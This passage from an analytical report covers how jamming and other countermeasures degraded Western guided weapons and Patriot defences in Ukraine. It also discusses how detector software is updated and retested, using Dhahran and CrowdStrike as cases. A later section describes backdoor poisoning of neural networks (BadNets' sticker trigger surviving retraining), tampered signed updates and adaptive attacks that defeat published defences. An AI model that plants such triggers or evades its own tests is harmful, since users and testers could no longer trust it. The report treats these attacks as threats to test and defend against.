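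These dates show that the shell worked for longer than six weeks. *Electronic warfare*, a magazine article from August 2023, says that gunners were delighted with Excalibur early in the war and that shells began to miss in March 2023, with no successful hit for weeks at a time. It is the only one of these sources to name the month. If it is right, the shell worked for months before the drop, which may well have been sudden, and six weeks could be how long the drop took.

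The 6% is less certain than the fall itself. According to the study, crews fired far fewer shells towards the end, and nobody saw where many of them landed. If, for example, observers saw 50 shells land in August and three of them hit, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 17%, still far below 55%. The published costs don't quite match the fall from 55% to 6% either, since that fall should have made a successful strike nine times as expensive. The study's figures are $300,000 in January and $1.9 million in August, a sixfold rise.

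Kyiv Post suggests other reasons for misses, such as wrong target heights and crews who skipped the shell's lengthy programming. These errors could explain the decline only if they became much more common during 2023. A more serious objection to the jamming explanation is that guided shells from other countries, including some that do not use GPS, also became less accurate, and nobody has explained why. Jamming probably caused most of Excalibur's decline, but something else may have affected guided shells in general.

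No fix for Excalibur had reached Ukraine by May 2024, so its adaptation time is unknown. By then, gunners had mostly gone back to ordinary shells, and the United States had stopped sending Excalibur about six months earlier.

### A bomb kit with a dated repair

The JDAM is a conventional guidance kit that uses inertial sensors and GPS to make an ordinary bomb glide to a set of coordinates. Ukraine first used it in February 2023. According to assessments that The Washington Post obtained, its success rate dropped within weeks, and bombs missed by 20 metres to 1.2 km. RUSI's *Jamming JDAM* discusses leaked American documents that describe the same problem, so the evidence does not come only from Ukraine.

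The largest misses are too big to result from loss of GPS alone. The US Air Force says that without GPS, half of these bombs should still land within 30 metres of the target on flights of up to 100 seconds, as long as the aircraft gives the kit an accurate starting position. A miss of 1.2 km suggests that the kit either received an inaccurate starting position or followed false GPS signals. Kyiv Post says it is unclear whether Ukraine's Soviet-designed jets can give the bombs the encrypted GPS data that Western aircraft supply.

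The manufacturer delivered improved kits in May 2023. If the trouble began in March, adapting took about two months. Russia then stepped up its jamming, and hit rates reached their lowest point in July, about two months after the repair. In the earlier timing model, two months to repair and two months until the next countermeasure would mean that the bombs were exposed half the time. Exposed bombs still had some value, since the hit rate stayed above 60% for much of the year. The United States later planned to fit some kits with a seeker that homes on the jammers.

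Another weapon, the small GBU-39 bomb, shows that resistance to jamming depends on more than the guidance. Nearly 90% of the GBU-39s that Ukrainian aircraft dropped hit their targets, although Ukraine had received them only in November 2023 and the last of the assessments dates from April 2024. The GLSDB, a version of the same bomb launched from the ground by a rocket, did badly. William LaPlante, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, said that an adapted weapon, which experts took to be the GLSDB, had failed because of jamming and tactical and logistical problems.

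Reports differ on how effective the rockets of the American HIMARS launcher remained under jamming, because effectiveness depends on the target. One senior Ukrainian official said that jamming had made them completely ineffective by the second year of the war. The Washington Post also reports that Kyiv still considered them effective, although jamming could push them 15 metres or more off target. An error of that size matters little against a large ammunition depot, but a rocket aimed at a pontoon bridge would land in the water.

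Ukrainian crews worked around the jamming before any new equipment arrived, for example by sending drones to destroy known jammers before they fired. Their commanders also asked for older, unguided cluster rockets, which don't rely on a signal that can be jammed and which affect a wide area. Britain's Storm Shadow missile was less affected by jamming because it also matches the terrain below against a stored map, as visual navigation does.

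### Drones change how they receive orders

Radio jamming has forced a longer series of changes to small drones, but the dates are less precise. Commercial quadcopters, the most common drones in the first year of the war, received commands on a standard frequency. Meduza reports that operators of the Chinese-made Mavic received new software that let them change frequency "just months" into the jamming fight. Like most later fixes, this was a change to conventional software.

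Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army with 38 interviewees, reports that first-person-view drones mainly used two radio bands in 2023 but had spread across a much wider range by 2024–25. No single frequency had become harder to jam, but both armies would have needed far more jammers, at much greater expense, to cover the whole range. Molloy finds that jammers along the front still leave gaps.

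Anyone with a receiver on the right frequency could watch an analogue drone's video feed and work out what it was about to attack. Newer digital links can hop between frequencies, which makes them much harder to intercept.

Between 2024 and 2026, more drones began to replace the radio link with a thin fibre-optic cable that trails behind the drone and carries the video and the pilot's commands, so a jammer has no signal to disrupt. The method has since spread to other wars. Meduza writes that almost all the drones Hezbollah flew against Israeli forces in Lebanon were fibre-optic.

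Over the same period, drones gained terminal guidance and visual navigation, and learned systems entered the sequence for the first time. A jammer that worked against last year's drones may be useless against one with a camera and a detector, while a disguise that would have had no effect on a radio-controlled drone may now work.

Learned systems also guide some interceptor drones. Russia's Yolka, which finds its target by machine vision, reportedly works less well when launched towards the sun. Glare would also impair a conventional camera tracker, so the problem may not come from what the software learned. Meduza's report gives no date for the discovery of the problem or for any fix.

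Patt also told Congress that a radio in Ukraine lasts about three months before its users must reprogram or replace it, and that a new weapon performs at its best for about two weeks before countermeasures emerge. Others often quote both figures. However, Defense One quotes him as telling the same hearing that radios last about three weeks, so one of the two radio figures is off by a factor of about four.

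He also said that Ukrainian units with their own programmers achieve about 50% "efficiency" with their drones, while units that depend on companies struggle to reach 20%. The gap could arise if a programmer in the unit can change the software in a day and a distant company needs weeks. But Patt does not define efficiency, and units that attract programmers may also have better pilots and more money.

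### Russian missiles that swerve before impact

Ukraine defended itself with the American Patriot system, and Russia improved the missiles it was firing. Patriot tracks an incoming missile by radar and fires an interceptor to destroy it. Ukraine has few other ways to stop Russia's ballistic missiles, which are mainly the Russian Iskander-M, its air-launched relative the Kinzhal, and the North Korean KN-23.

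Patriot's guidance appears to be conventional. In May 2025 Yurii Ihnat, the Ukrainian Air Force's spokesman, said that its software calculates where its interceptor will meet the incoming missile, which is harder when the missile manoeuvres. He said that Russia had upgraded its missiles to manoeuvre and added radar decoys.

The US Defense Intelligence Agency also found that Ukraine struggled to use Patriot consistently, partly because Russian missiles could now change course. The War Zone's *Ukraine's Patriots Now Struggling To Intercept Enhanced Russian Ballistic Missiles* quotes the finding, which appeared in a quarterly report to Congress from the Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve (2025), the American official who oversees aid to Ukraine. The report's two examples do little to support the finding. Ukraine shot down one of seven ballistic missiles on 28 June, but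 it stopped seven of 13 on 9 July, which is well above its average.

On 2 October 2025, the Financial Times reported that Ukraine's interception rate for ballistic missiles fell from 37% in August to 6% in September, even though Russia launched fewer of them in September. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia modified its missiles to evade Ukrainian air defence* (2025) relayed the report. Firstpost traces the figures to Ukrainian air force data compiled by the Centre for Information Resilience, a British research group.

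Two other counts give context for those percentages: a dataset by the Ukrainian researcher Petro Ivaniuk, which RUSI's *Iskander* uses, and monthly figures from the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation.

| Period in 2025 | Launched | Intercepted | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to start of summer | 128 | 20 | 16% | RUSI |
| June to September | 179 | 67 | 37% | RUSI |
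| 1–24 October | 78 | 14 | 18% | RUSI |
| Whole of October | 108 | Not given | About 15% | Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung |

The foundation says that launches rose by 240% from September to October, which implies about 32 in September. At an interception rate of 6%, Ukraine would have stopped about two of those missiles. If it had stopped four more in a single attack, the September rate would have been 19%, about the same as October's, so the drop to 6% depends on very few missiles. The fall from summer to autumn is better established because both counts show it.

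Summer is the unusual period in this table. In October, Ukraine intercepted about the same share of missiles as at the start of the year. Ihnat had described the manoeuvres in May, before Ukraine's best months. If the same manoeuvres caused the autumn decline, they should have kept the summer rate down too, unless Russia changed them again in September.

Even the summer average is misleading, because Ukraine intercepted no ballistic missiles in 36 of the 50 attacks that summer and made 52 of its 67 interceptions in six attacks. RUSI finds the same pattern across 939 launches since 2022, with Ukraine tending to stop either nearly all the missiles in an attack or none. The failures are therefore strongly correlated. Shared software could cause this pattern, but so could geography, because every missile gets through when Russia attacks a town with no Patriot battery.

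The counts conflict. RUSI lists an attack that summer with 27 missiles, but CSIS's *Russia's Intense Air Campaign in October* calls 26 missiles on 16 October a record and puts the previous high at 14.

### Why fewer missiles were stopped

A steeper dive is a plausible cause. The sideways force a missile can use for turning is proportional to

air density × speed²,

so doubling its speed quadruples the force. A steep dive keeps the missile fast and leaves the defender less time to react. Missile Matters' *What Happened to Ukraine's Ballistic Missile Defense?*, a newsletter article, adds that Russia could change the flight path in its planning software without altering the missile. The cost is a shorter range, which would fit Russia's recent choice of closer targets.

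RUSI doubts that an Iskander's turns would defeat Patriot's newer PAC-3 interceptor, which has hit much faster targets in tests. The older PAC-2 might not be able to follow them. Improved decoys would fit the reports of a Russian software upgrade better, because modern decoys need software to imitate the right radar signal. However, RUSI found no concrete evidence of improved decoys.

Ukraine's Air Force puts more weight on coverage. Missiles can approach a city from several directions, and a single battery cannot detect them all, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Air Force explains why Patriot systems have become less effective* (2025). RUSI is unconvinced that large coordinated attacks explain the decline, because Ukraine faced them from the start of the war and, on some readings of the data, does better against larger numbers of Iskanders.

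Russia may also have aimed more missiles at places without Patriots, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because RUSI reports a decline even around cities known to have a battery. Missile Matters says Ukraine would need to publish how many interceptions it attempted, not just how many missiles it stopped.

A shortage of interceptors would lower the rate without any change to the Russian missile. Early in the war, Ukrainian crews often fired two or three at each target, but Missile Matters thinks they later had to make do with one. If one interceptor succeeds 65% of the time, the middle of the range the newsletter gives for the PAC-3 before the drop, two would succeed

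1 − 0.35² ≈ 88%

of the time, provided their failures are independent. A manoeuvre that defeats one interceptor would probably defeat another of the same type, so the real gain from a second shot would be smaller. The shortage also existed in August, when Ukraine was doing well, so it cannot explain the fall in September unless it suddenly got worse.

By 2026 the shortage was much worse. Michigan Public's *The soaring demand for Patriot missiles, from the Middle East to Ukraine* (2026) reports that manufacturers make fewer than 1,000 interceptors a year, at about $4 million each, and that Russia and Iran have been firing ballistic missiles faster than interceptors are being made. Analysts cited by Army Times (2026) say the war with Iran used up so many American interceptors that rebuilding the stocks will take years.

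Polishchuk (2026), in *Why do Russian strikes on Kyiv become harder to intercept?*, blames this shortage for an attack on 2 July in which 24 of 28 ballistic and Zircon missiles got through. Ukraine also needs Patriot to stop the Zircon, a hypersonic missile. Later that month, Russia launched 41 missiles in one night, 35 of them ballistic missiles or Zircons, and Ukraine shot down 18 of the 41. At most six of those 18 were other types, so Ukraine stopped at least 12 of the 35 (34%), compared with four of 28 (14%) on 2 July. The rate varied too much within the month to show whether anyone has repaired Patriot's software.

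There are hints of such work. Ihnat said in May 2025 that he thought Ukraine's partners were already improving the system. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet, relayed a journalist's claim that Patriot had become much more capable, apparently that summer. The interception figures would fit an unannounced repair in early summer followed by a new Russian change in September, but they would also fit luck in a few large attacks. In April 2026 a Patriot commander said his crews now use one interceptor to destroy targets for which the firing rules call for two to four, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Air Force*. He was speaking in an Air Force publicity report and did not say how many shots missed.

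### Observed adaptation times

| System | Countermeasure | First effective use | First repair | Adaptation time | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excalibur shell (conventional) | Jamming | About March 2023 | None known by May 2024 | More than a year | Good for the decline, weak for its starting date |
| JDAM kit (conventional) | Jamming | About March 2023 | May 2023 | About two months | Fair: leaked assessments, seen by one newspaper |
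| Improved JDAM kit (conventional) | More jamming | Summer 2023 | No date published | Unknown | Fair for the decline, none for a repair |
| Mavic radio link (conventional) | Jamming | First year of the war | New software | "Just months" | Weak: a journalist's summary without dates |
| Patriot (conventional) | Manoeuvring missiles, perhaps decoys | By May 2025 | None confirmed | Unknown | Good for the manoeuvres, weak for their effect |
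| Truck detectors (learned) | Striped paint | Seen in May 2026, effect unproven | No date published | Unknown | Weak: photographs and official statements |

The JDAM is the only weapon for which both the countermeasure and the repair are dated to the month. The repair took two months, longer than the 24 days German night-fighters took to change their tactics after Hamburg but shorter than the roughly six months before most of them carried a new radar.

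The public record has gaps partly because armies keep fixes secret. An army that announces a fix prompts its opponent to look for the next weakness. A senior American defence official told The Washington Post that the Pentagon and manufacturers had sometimes provided solutions within hours or days, but gave no examples. If that is true, the public record leaves out the fastest fixes.

Failures become public when someone gains from revealing them. The Ukrainian officials who discussed the confidential assessments wanted manufacturers to pay attention to their problems, so they had reason to choose the worst cases. The American official was responding to a complaint about bureaucracy and had reason to choose the best ones. Companies that make guidance systems or jammers can advertise their successes without disclosing their other results.

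Weapons that fail early also produce little data. LaPlante said that soldiers in a fight for their lives will try a new weapon three times and throw it aside if it doesn't work. Three shots are too few to measure a hit rate, so a weapon that a countermeasure defeats almost immediately may never appear in a study. Excalibur appeared in one because it had worked well enough for crews to fire thousands of rounds.

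### Whether the intervals are shortening

Molloy writes that between mid-2024 and mid-2026 the war forced innovation cycles of weeks rather than months or years. Patt had already described a similar pace in early 2024, when he told Congress that a new weapon was at its best for about two weeks. The researchers who dismantle Russian drones for Ukraine's Defence Ministry still estimated that developing a countermeasure took four to six months. The estimates of weeks and months may both be correct, because a team can reprogram a radio much faster than it can find a way to counter a whole new drone.

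There are technical reasons to expect jammers to adapt faster. Watling and Sylvia explain that general-purpose radios can now do many jobs that once needed special equipment, so an army can reprogram a jammer for a new task. Software can also produce large numbers of jamming signals tailored to particular targets, which need less power for the same effect. These changes help forces defend against drones, though programmable radios in the drones help the attackers.

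Measuring a trend would require recording the same interval for the same kind of equipment over several years. The figures for drone and battlefield radios come closest, but they measure different intervals. In the first year of the war, Mavic operators waited "months" for a repair. By early 2024, a radio worked for either three weeks or three months before it needed one.

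## Software updates: what they repair, what they break and how they are retested

A radio that opponents can jam within weeks needs new software just as quickly, and a detector will too once an opponent finds a disguise that works against it. Retraining a detector may take only hours of computing, but getting a tested version onto every drone takes much longer. The new version can also have flaws that the old one didn't.

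### From a missed target to a new version

Someone first has to pool the crews' results and notice that drones are missing their targets more often than usual. The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on three of the ten didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were still in early stages, so those officials may have had no plan to describe yet.

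In *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2017 paper for the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), Vignard warns that a flaw shared by every weapon of a class might stay hidden longer in autonomous weapons, because their operators are farther away in space and time.

Developers then need pictures of whatever fooled the detector. If a drone has no radio link, its pictures are lost when it crashes, so the developers may have to send another drone to film the target, or copy the disguise onto a vehicle of their own and photograph it. People label the pictures, and the developers retrain the detector.

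Testing takes longer than retraining if it includes flights, which need good weather, an available test range and targets. Officials must then approve the new version. In the United States, approving a counter-drone system has typically taken months, and the Pentagon wants to cut that to days or weeks.

Updates install quickly on drones connected to a network. Drones in storage have no connection, so a technician has to open each crate, plug in a cable, load the file and check that it works. If this takes ten minutes per drone, one person can update 48 drones in an eight-hour day and would need about 104 working days to update a stockpile of 5,000. A guidance module sold to dozens of manufacturers adds another delay, because each manufacturer should test the new version in its own drone.

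### Dhahran, 1991

The best-documented case of a repair that arrived too late involves conventional software. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery that should have defended them never fired. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the General Accounting Office, the congressional watchdog, traced the failure to the battery's clock.

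The Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second and multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has endless digits, as a third does in decimal. The computer kept only 24 bits of it, which lost about 0.000000095 seconds per count. The battery had been running for more than 100 hours, or 3.6 million counts, so the error was

3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds.

To track a missile, the radar predicts where it will be next and searches only a small region around that point, called the range gate. The investigators calculated that the clock error had moved the range gate by 687 metres, so the radar was searching an empty piece of sky.

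Robert Skeel's *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992) explains how an incomplete software update made the Patriot less accurate. The system's prediction depends on the interval between two radar pulses. An error shared by both times cancels when the computer subtracts one from the other. When programmers modified the software to cope with fast ballistic missiles, they added a more accurate time conversion, but not everywhere it was needed. The computer was then subtracting a less accurate time from a more accurate one, so the error no longer cancelled.

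On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army received Israeli data showing that the range gate shifted by 20% after eight hours of continuous running. Programmers released a corrected version on 16 February. On 21 February the Army warned Patriot users that "very long run times" could cause trouble, but didn't define "very long". Officials had assumed that nobody ran a battery that long without a break. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. The Army attributed the delay to the time it took to arrange air and ground transport in a war.

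The programmers needed five days and delivery took another ten. In the earlier timing model, this was a short adaptation time followed by a slow installation. Crews could also have reset the clock without waiting for a delivery by restarting the computer, which took about a minute. A message telling them to restart every eight hours would probably have kept the radar searching in the right place.

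It might not have saved the soldiers. The battery at Dhahran never fired at the Scud, and it might have missed if it had. In a separate review, the General Accounting Office found strong evidence in only about 9% of engagements that a Patriot had destroyed a Scud's warhead.

### Fixing five cases and breaking two

The programmers could trace the Patriot's fault to particular lines of code, but a learned detector has no line that deals with striped trucks. Retraining it to recognise them may adjust all its parameters. Because each parameter affects how the detector handles many kinds of picture, this can make it worse at tasks it already did well.

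Suppose that the old version of a detector finds 90 of 100 test vehicles and the new version finds 93.

| | New version finds it | New version misses it |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version finds it** | 88 | 2 |
| **Old version misses it** | 5 | 5 |

The update fixed five cases and broke two. The two broken cases are regressions, which the old version handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. The overall score alone doesn't show them, because it rose from 90 to 93.

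An opponent needs to exploit only one of the two new misses. If the detector missed a truck because it was carrying hay, the opponent can put hay on every truck. The detector would still find 93% of the vehicles in the developers' test, but few of those on the road.

The example is also weak evidence that the update helped at all. Seven results changed, five of them for the better. If each change were equally likely to be an improvement or a regression, at least five of the seven would be improvements 23% of the time. A hundred pictures are too few to judge the update's average effect, let alone to find rare regressions. If hay trucks make up 1% of the pictures available for testing, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none. Developers would need about 300 pictures to be 95% sure of including one.

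Researchers measure regressions by running both versions on the same pictures and counting the share that change from right to wrong, which they call the negative flip rate. It is 2% in this example. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2021), by researchers at Amazon, introduced a way to lower it. During training, the program minimises

ordinary error + *λ* × *w* × *d*.

Here *d* measures how far the new network's output for a picture is from the old network's, and *w* is larger for pictures that the old network got right. The number *λ* sets the weight that the developers give to consistency. The formula therefore penalizes the new network for changing a correct answer, and penalizes it less, or not at all, for changing a wrong one.

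The Amazon researchers also found fewer regressions when they combined the answers of several networks. Networks trained from different random starting points make some different mistakes, and combining their answers averages out some of the mistakes peculiar to each. A small drone may not have the computing power to run several detectors, but developers can train a single network to imitate the group.

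An update meant to make a network harder to attack can itself cause regressions. Angioni and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, compared image classifiers that other researchers had hardened by adversarial training. They found that a newer classifier could resist attacks better on average and still fail on images where the older one had withstood every attack tested. Their method retrains the newer classifier with a penalty for losing resistance that the older one had, which reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

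Research so far generally lets developers measure regressions easily and reduce their number, but not rule them out. In *MUSCLE* (2024), researchers at Apple cut regressions between two generations of a language model by up to 40%, so most remained even in the best case. Experiments on regressions have used standard photo collections and language tasks, and nobody seems to have published one on a military detector.

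Keeping the new version close to the old one also has a drawback. The two are likely to share more of their remaining flaws, so a countermeasure that an opponent developed on a captured older drone has a better chance of working on the updated one. Larger changes, however, can weaken ordinary performance. The original KataGo beat its most heavily repaired version in most ordinary games.

People adapt to a detector's mistakes too. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) had volunteers make decisions with a simulated AI adviser, and the volunteers learned when they could trust it. An update that made the adviser more accurate could still make the team perform worse if it introduced errors in cases people had stopped checking. A drone operator who has learned that the software never confuses an ambulance with a military truck may approve a target labelled as a truck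 too quickly after an update introduces that error.

### One file and 8.5 million computers

In July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike showed how much damage quickly delivered updates can do. Its Falcon program runs deep inside Windows and looks for signs of hacking. CrowdStrike regularly sends Falcon small data files describing new attack methods, so customers don't have to wait for a new version of the program.

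At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out a file that made Falcon check 21 values, but the program supplied only 20. Looking for the missing value, Falcon read memory it wasn't supposed to use, and Windows crashed.

According to CrowdStrike's own analysis, published that August, an automatic checker approved the file because the checker was also written on the assumption that there would be 21 values. CrowdStrike had tested this type of file in March and had since sent out several without trouble. The fault had been in every copy of Falcon for months, but those earlier files didn't trigger it because none of them made Falcon read the twenty-first value.

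CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then, Microsoft estimated, it had crashed 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines but including some at airlines, hospitals and banks. Many crashed again each time they restarted, before they could download the corrected version, so someone had to delete the file from each one by hand. By 29 July, ten days after the update, about 99% of the Windows machines that used Falcon were running it again.

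A system for preventing attacks caused this common-mode failure, with no attacker involved. The failure spread so widely because the update path worked so well. If the file had travelled as slowly as the Patriot software, the first few customers would have discovered the fault while everyone else was still running the old version.

CrowdStrike had already let customers postpone new versions of the program itself, but not data files, which went to everyone at once. It has since begun to release data files in stages. The parameters of a drone's detector are also data. An army might test and stage every change to its flight software and still send new parameters to the whole force overnight, even though those parameters can change what a drone attacks.

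### How long to wait before updating everyone

In a staged release, developers install the update on a small share of the drones, watch for problems and then install it on the rest. This leaves most drones with the old flaw for longer while the enemy is exploiting it.

Suppose that a new version has a probability *f* of containing a fault that disables every drone, and that recovery takes *R* days. Installing it everywhere at once then loses, on average, *f* × *R* days of use per drone. A staged release that always catches the fault avoids almost all of this, but leaves the rest of the force exposed to the countermeasure for *s* more days. If the countermeasure defeats an extra share *h* of attacks, staging is better on average when

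*f* × *R* > *s* × *h*.

With a 2% chance of a fault and a ten-day recovery, as at CrowdStrike, the left side is 0.2. If a paint scheme raises misses from 25% to 60%, *h* is 0.35, so the trial is worthwhile only if it lasts less than 0.2 / 0.35 = 0.57 days, or about 14 hours. These numbers are invented, but the example suggests that an army losing many of its attacks to a known countermeasure should test briefly. If the countermeasure defeated only one attack in fifty, the same trial could last up to ten days.

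The average understates the case for staging because it does not reflect whether losses come all at once. Drones that miss more often are a nuisance spread over many days, but losing every drone on the same morning could decide a battle. A commander who fears such a loss will accept a longer trial than the formula gives.

But the short trial in a staged release catches only obvious faults. The CrowdStrike file crashed computers almost at once, so a trial on a few hundred machines would have revealed the problem within minutes. A detector that no longer recognises trucks loaded with hay will seem normal until it has flown over several of them. Developers therefore have to look for this kind of regression before release, by testing the updated detector on stored pictures.

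In Breaking Defense's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, Shane Shaneman of Carnegie Mellon University argues that an adversary can work out the weaknesses of a model that doesn't change, so its owner should constantly adjust its parameters. This would help against an attack fitted closely to one version, but Crawford and colleagues' experiments suggest it would help less against attacks that work outdoors. Every adjustment would also bring new regressions and require another round of tests.

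### Tampered software and misleading data

An opponent who can alter an update can insert a flaw instead of having to find one. The Pentagon recognised this danger in 2012 in its first policy on autonomous weapons. The Federation of American Scientists noted at the time that the policy listed infiltration of the supply chain among the causes of failure, alongside jamming, spoofing and decoys.

Vignard describes malicious code that could sit unnoticed in a weapon until an opponent triggers it. She doubts that any system can be made completely secure, and cites a 2014 review of American weapons. After that review, the head of the Pentagon's test office concluded that nearly all the weapons tested were significantly vulnerable to cyberattack and that testers were still finding new weaknesses.

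The standard protection is a digital signature, a code that only the developer can produce and that stops matching if anyone changes the file. The signature protects the file on its way to the drone, but not while it is still on the developer's computers. In 2020 investigators discovered that hackers had inserted code into network software from the American company SolarWinds before the company signed it. The United States later identified the hackers as Russian intelligence. Up to 18,000 customers installed the tampered updates, which had valid signatures.

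Learned systems can also be corrupted through their training data. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg imagined a developer who pays an outside company to train a network. They trained one to read American road signs normally, except that it mistook a stop sign with a particular sticker for a speed-limit sign. Ordinary tests would miss this because their pictures do not contain the sticker. When they retrained the network on Swedish signs, part of the hidden behaviour survived, and the sticker lowered accuracy by an average of 25 percentage points. An army that builds on someone else's model could inherit such a flaw and carry it through its own updates.

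Combat video carries a milder version of the same risk, because the enemy decides what the camera records. A model retrained on this video may learn a pattern that the enemy plans to abandon, or one that also appears on civilian vehicles. Checking where the video came from doesn't help when it is genuine. Developers need test images from other sources, such as the separate set that Ukraine's Avengers team keeps.

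In *Subverting Skynet* (2022), Lennart Maschmeyer, who studies cyber conflict, weighs the military promise of autonomous weapons against the danger of attacks of this kind. He treats them as subversion, in which an opponent exploits a system to make it work against its owner. A jammer can make a drone miss, but an opponent who controls the drone's software could in principle make it ignore one side's vehicles or attack its own side.

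In his earlier paper *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), he gave a reason to doubt that this will happen often. He argued that secret operations against computer systems tend to trade speed, effect and control against one another. An attacker who moves fast is more likely to lose control or achieve little, and one who wants a large effect usually needs long preparation. Frequent updates could disrupt that preparation by replacing the software it depends on, but they would also give the attacker more deliveries to tamper with.

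Armies have a reason to share code despite these risks because, as Vignard points out, different suppliers' systems are hard to test together. Recent American policy leans towards sharing. A Pentagon software instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 requires departments to reuse existing software before they develop their own, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. It also requires human approval of AI-written changes to safety-critical functions, and a record of the models and main datasets that developers used to generate or test software with AI. This record would help investigators find which systems had used a poisoned dataset, though it can't prevent the poisoning.

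### American rules on retesting

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, whose current version dates from 2023. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, if machine learning changes how a system operates, the system must be tested and evaluated again to show that it has kept its safety features and still works as intended.

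Read strictly, the retesting requirement would apply to every retrained detector. Deciding how much to retest is hard. Repeating all the flight trials after each change could take longer than the enemy needs to repaint its trucks, while rerunning only the old safety checks might miss a fault introduced by the update. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive contains no specific testing protocols for AI. This is compatible with the retesting requirement, since a rule can require a new test without specifying what it must include.

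Vignard notes that a weapon that keeps learning after its release may not behave as it did during its legal or safety review. Each copy could also learn something different, so testers would have no single version to examine. Developers avoid these problems by freezing the parameters between updates, which seems to be how the drones in Ukraine work.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, this is the first time the policy has had a fixed revision cycle. The update was due in early September, but no new version seems to have been published by mid-November, so the 2023 version still appears to apply.

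Other orders have called for speed. Under a January 2026 Pentagon strategy, officials must make the latest commercial AI models available within 30 days of their public release. The June memorandum gave agencies 120 days to change their purchasing procedures so they can quickly adopt advanced models from several companies, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. These rules mainly concern general-purpose models like those behind chatbots, not the small detectors aboard drones, but they could affect targeting if a general-purpose model helps choose what the drones attack.

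The order closest to the subject is a memo on counter-drone systems that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* lists its main provisions:

- The armed services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk.
- If tests point to a low or manageable risk, officials should grant interim or time-limited approval while the remaining paperwork is completed.
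- Commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system.

Much depends on what counts as a material change. New parameters don't change the drone's weight, explosive or engine, so an official could reasonably decide that nothing material has changed. But the same parameters might make an interceptor chase a different kind of aircraft. The Pentagon's announcement, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, refers to the same "system, configuration and use case", and a retrained detector is arguably a new configuration. Neither account settles the question. The CrowdStrike file had the same format as files that had already worked, and would probably have passed as an immaterial change.

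Time-limited approval suits learned systems better than permanent approval. An army could, for instance, approve a detector for 60 days, record its hit rate during that period, and renew the approval only if the rate had not fallen.

In a January speech quoted by KJZZ, Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". The staging calculation partly supports him when a countermeasure defeats a third of attacks. It doesn't support skipping the trial altogether, because a trial of a few hours would cause little delay and would catch the worst faults.

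Responsibility for testing is also changing. In September Hegseth set up Project Agincourt, which is to produce an autonomous warfare command by October 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* expects one office in the project to handle development testing and a task force to handle operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate Armed Services Committee bill would give a similar command its own operational test authority, but Congress had not passed it by 17 November, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

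Testers who work alongside the users can retest an update sooner and know what the enemy is doing now. They also answer to the commanders who want the drones, which gives them a reason to overlook a poor result. The Pentagon's independent test office, DOT&E, exists to resist that pressure. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff to 46 people, about half its previous size.

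The project's leaders want commanders in each region to choose their own mix of systems instead of adopting one set everywhere, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. If the drones also use different detectors, this could limit common-mode failures, but there would be more versions to retest.

### What a red team can find before the enemy does

A red team is a group of testers who act as the enemy. Its members might try to hide vehicles from a detector, plant misleading data or study a captured drone, and then report what worked.

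DARPA funded much of the public groundwork for retesting through a programme called GARD, which began in 2019. GARD's teams released Armory, which runs the same attacks against different defences, and contributed to a widely used library of attack and defence software. They also published APRICOT, a set of more than 1,000 photographs of printed adversarial patches in real places. With these tools, a developer can rerun every known attack after each update, which is the easiest way to check whether the update has made the model less resistant.

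Testing an update against known attacks is only a minimum. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got past thirteen published defences by designing attacks for each one, even though the defences' inventors had already tried to attack them. A test with a fixed list of attacks would have passed such defences. Similarly, the KataGo versions that beat every earlier attacker lost to new ones.

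DARPA's SABER programme, which followed in 2025, is supposed to turn this research into a working red team for battlefield systems. DARPA says it covers ground and air vehicles, and attacks through printed patches, poisoned data and stolen models. DARPA has apparently published no results from any exercise, so outsiders can't tell how often fielded detectors fail or whether the Pentagon has repaired them. The secrecy is understandable, because a list of successful attacks would help an opponent as much as a developer.

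DOT&E has published more about methods than about results. Its report for 2016, which Vignard quotes, concluded that complex and autonomous systems would need "continuous and integrated testing". In December 2024, DOT&E issued a manual on operational tests of autonomous and AI-enabled systems.

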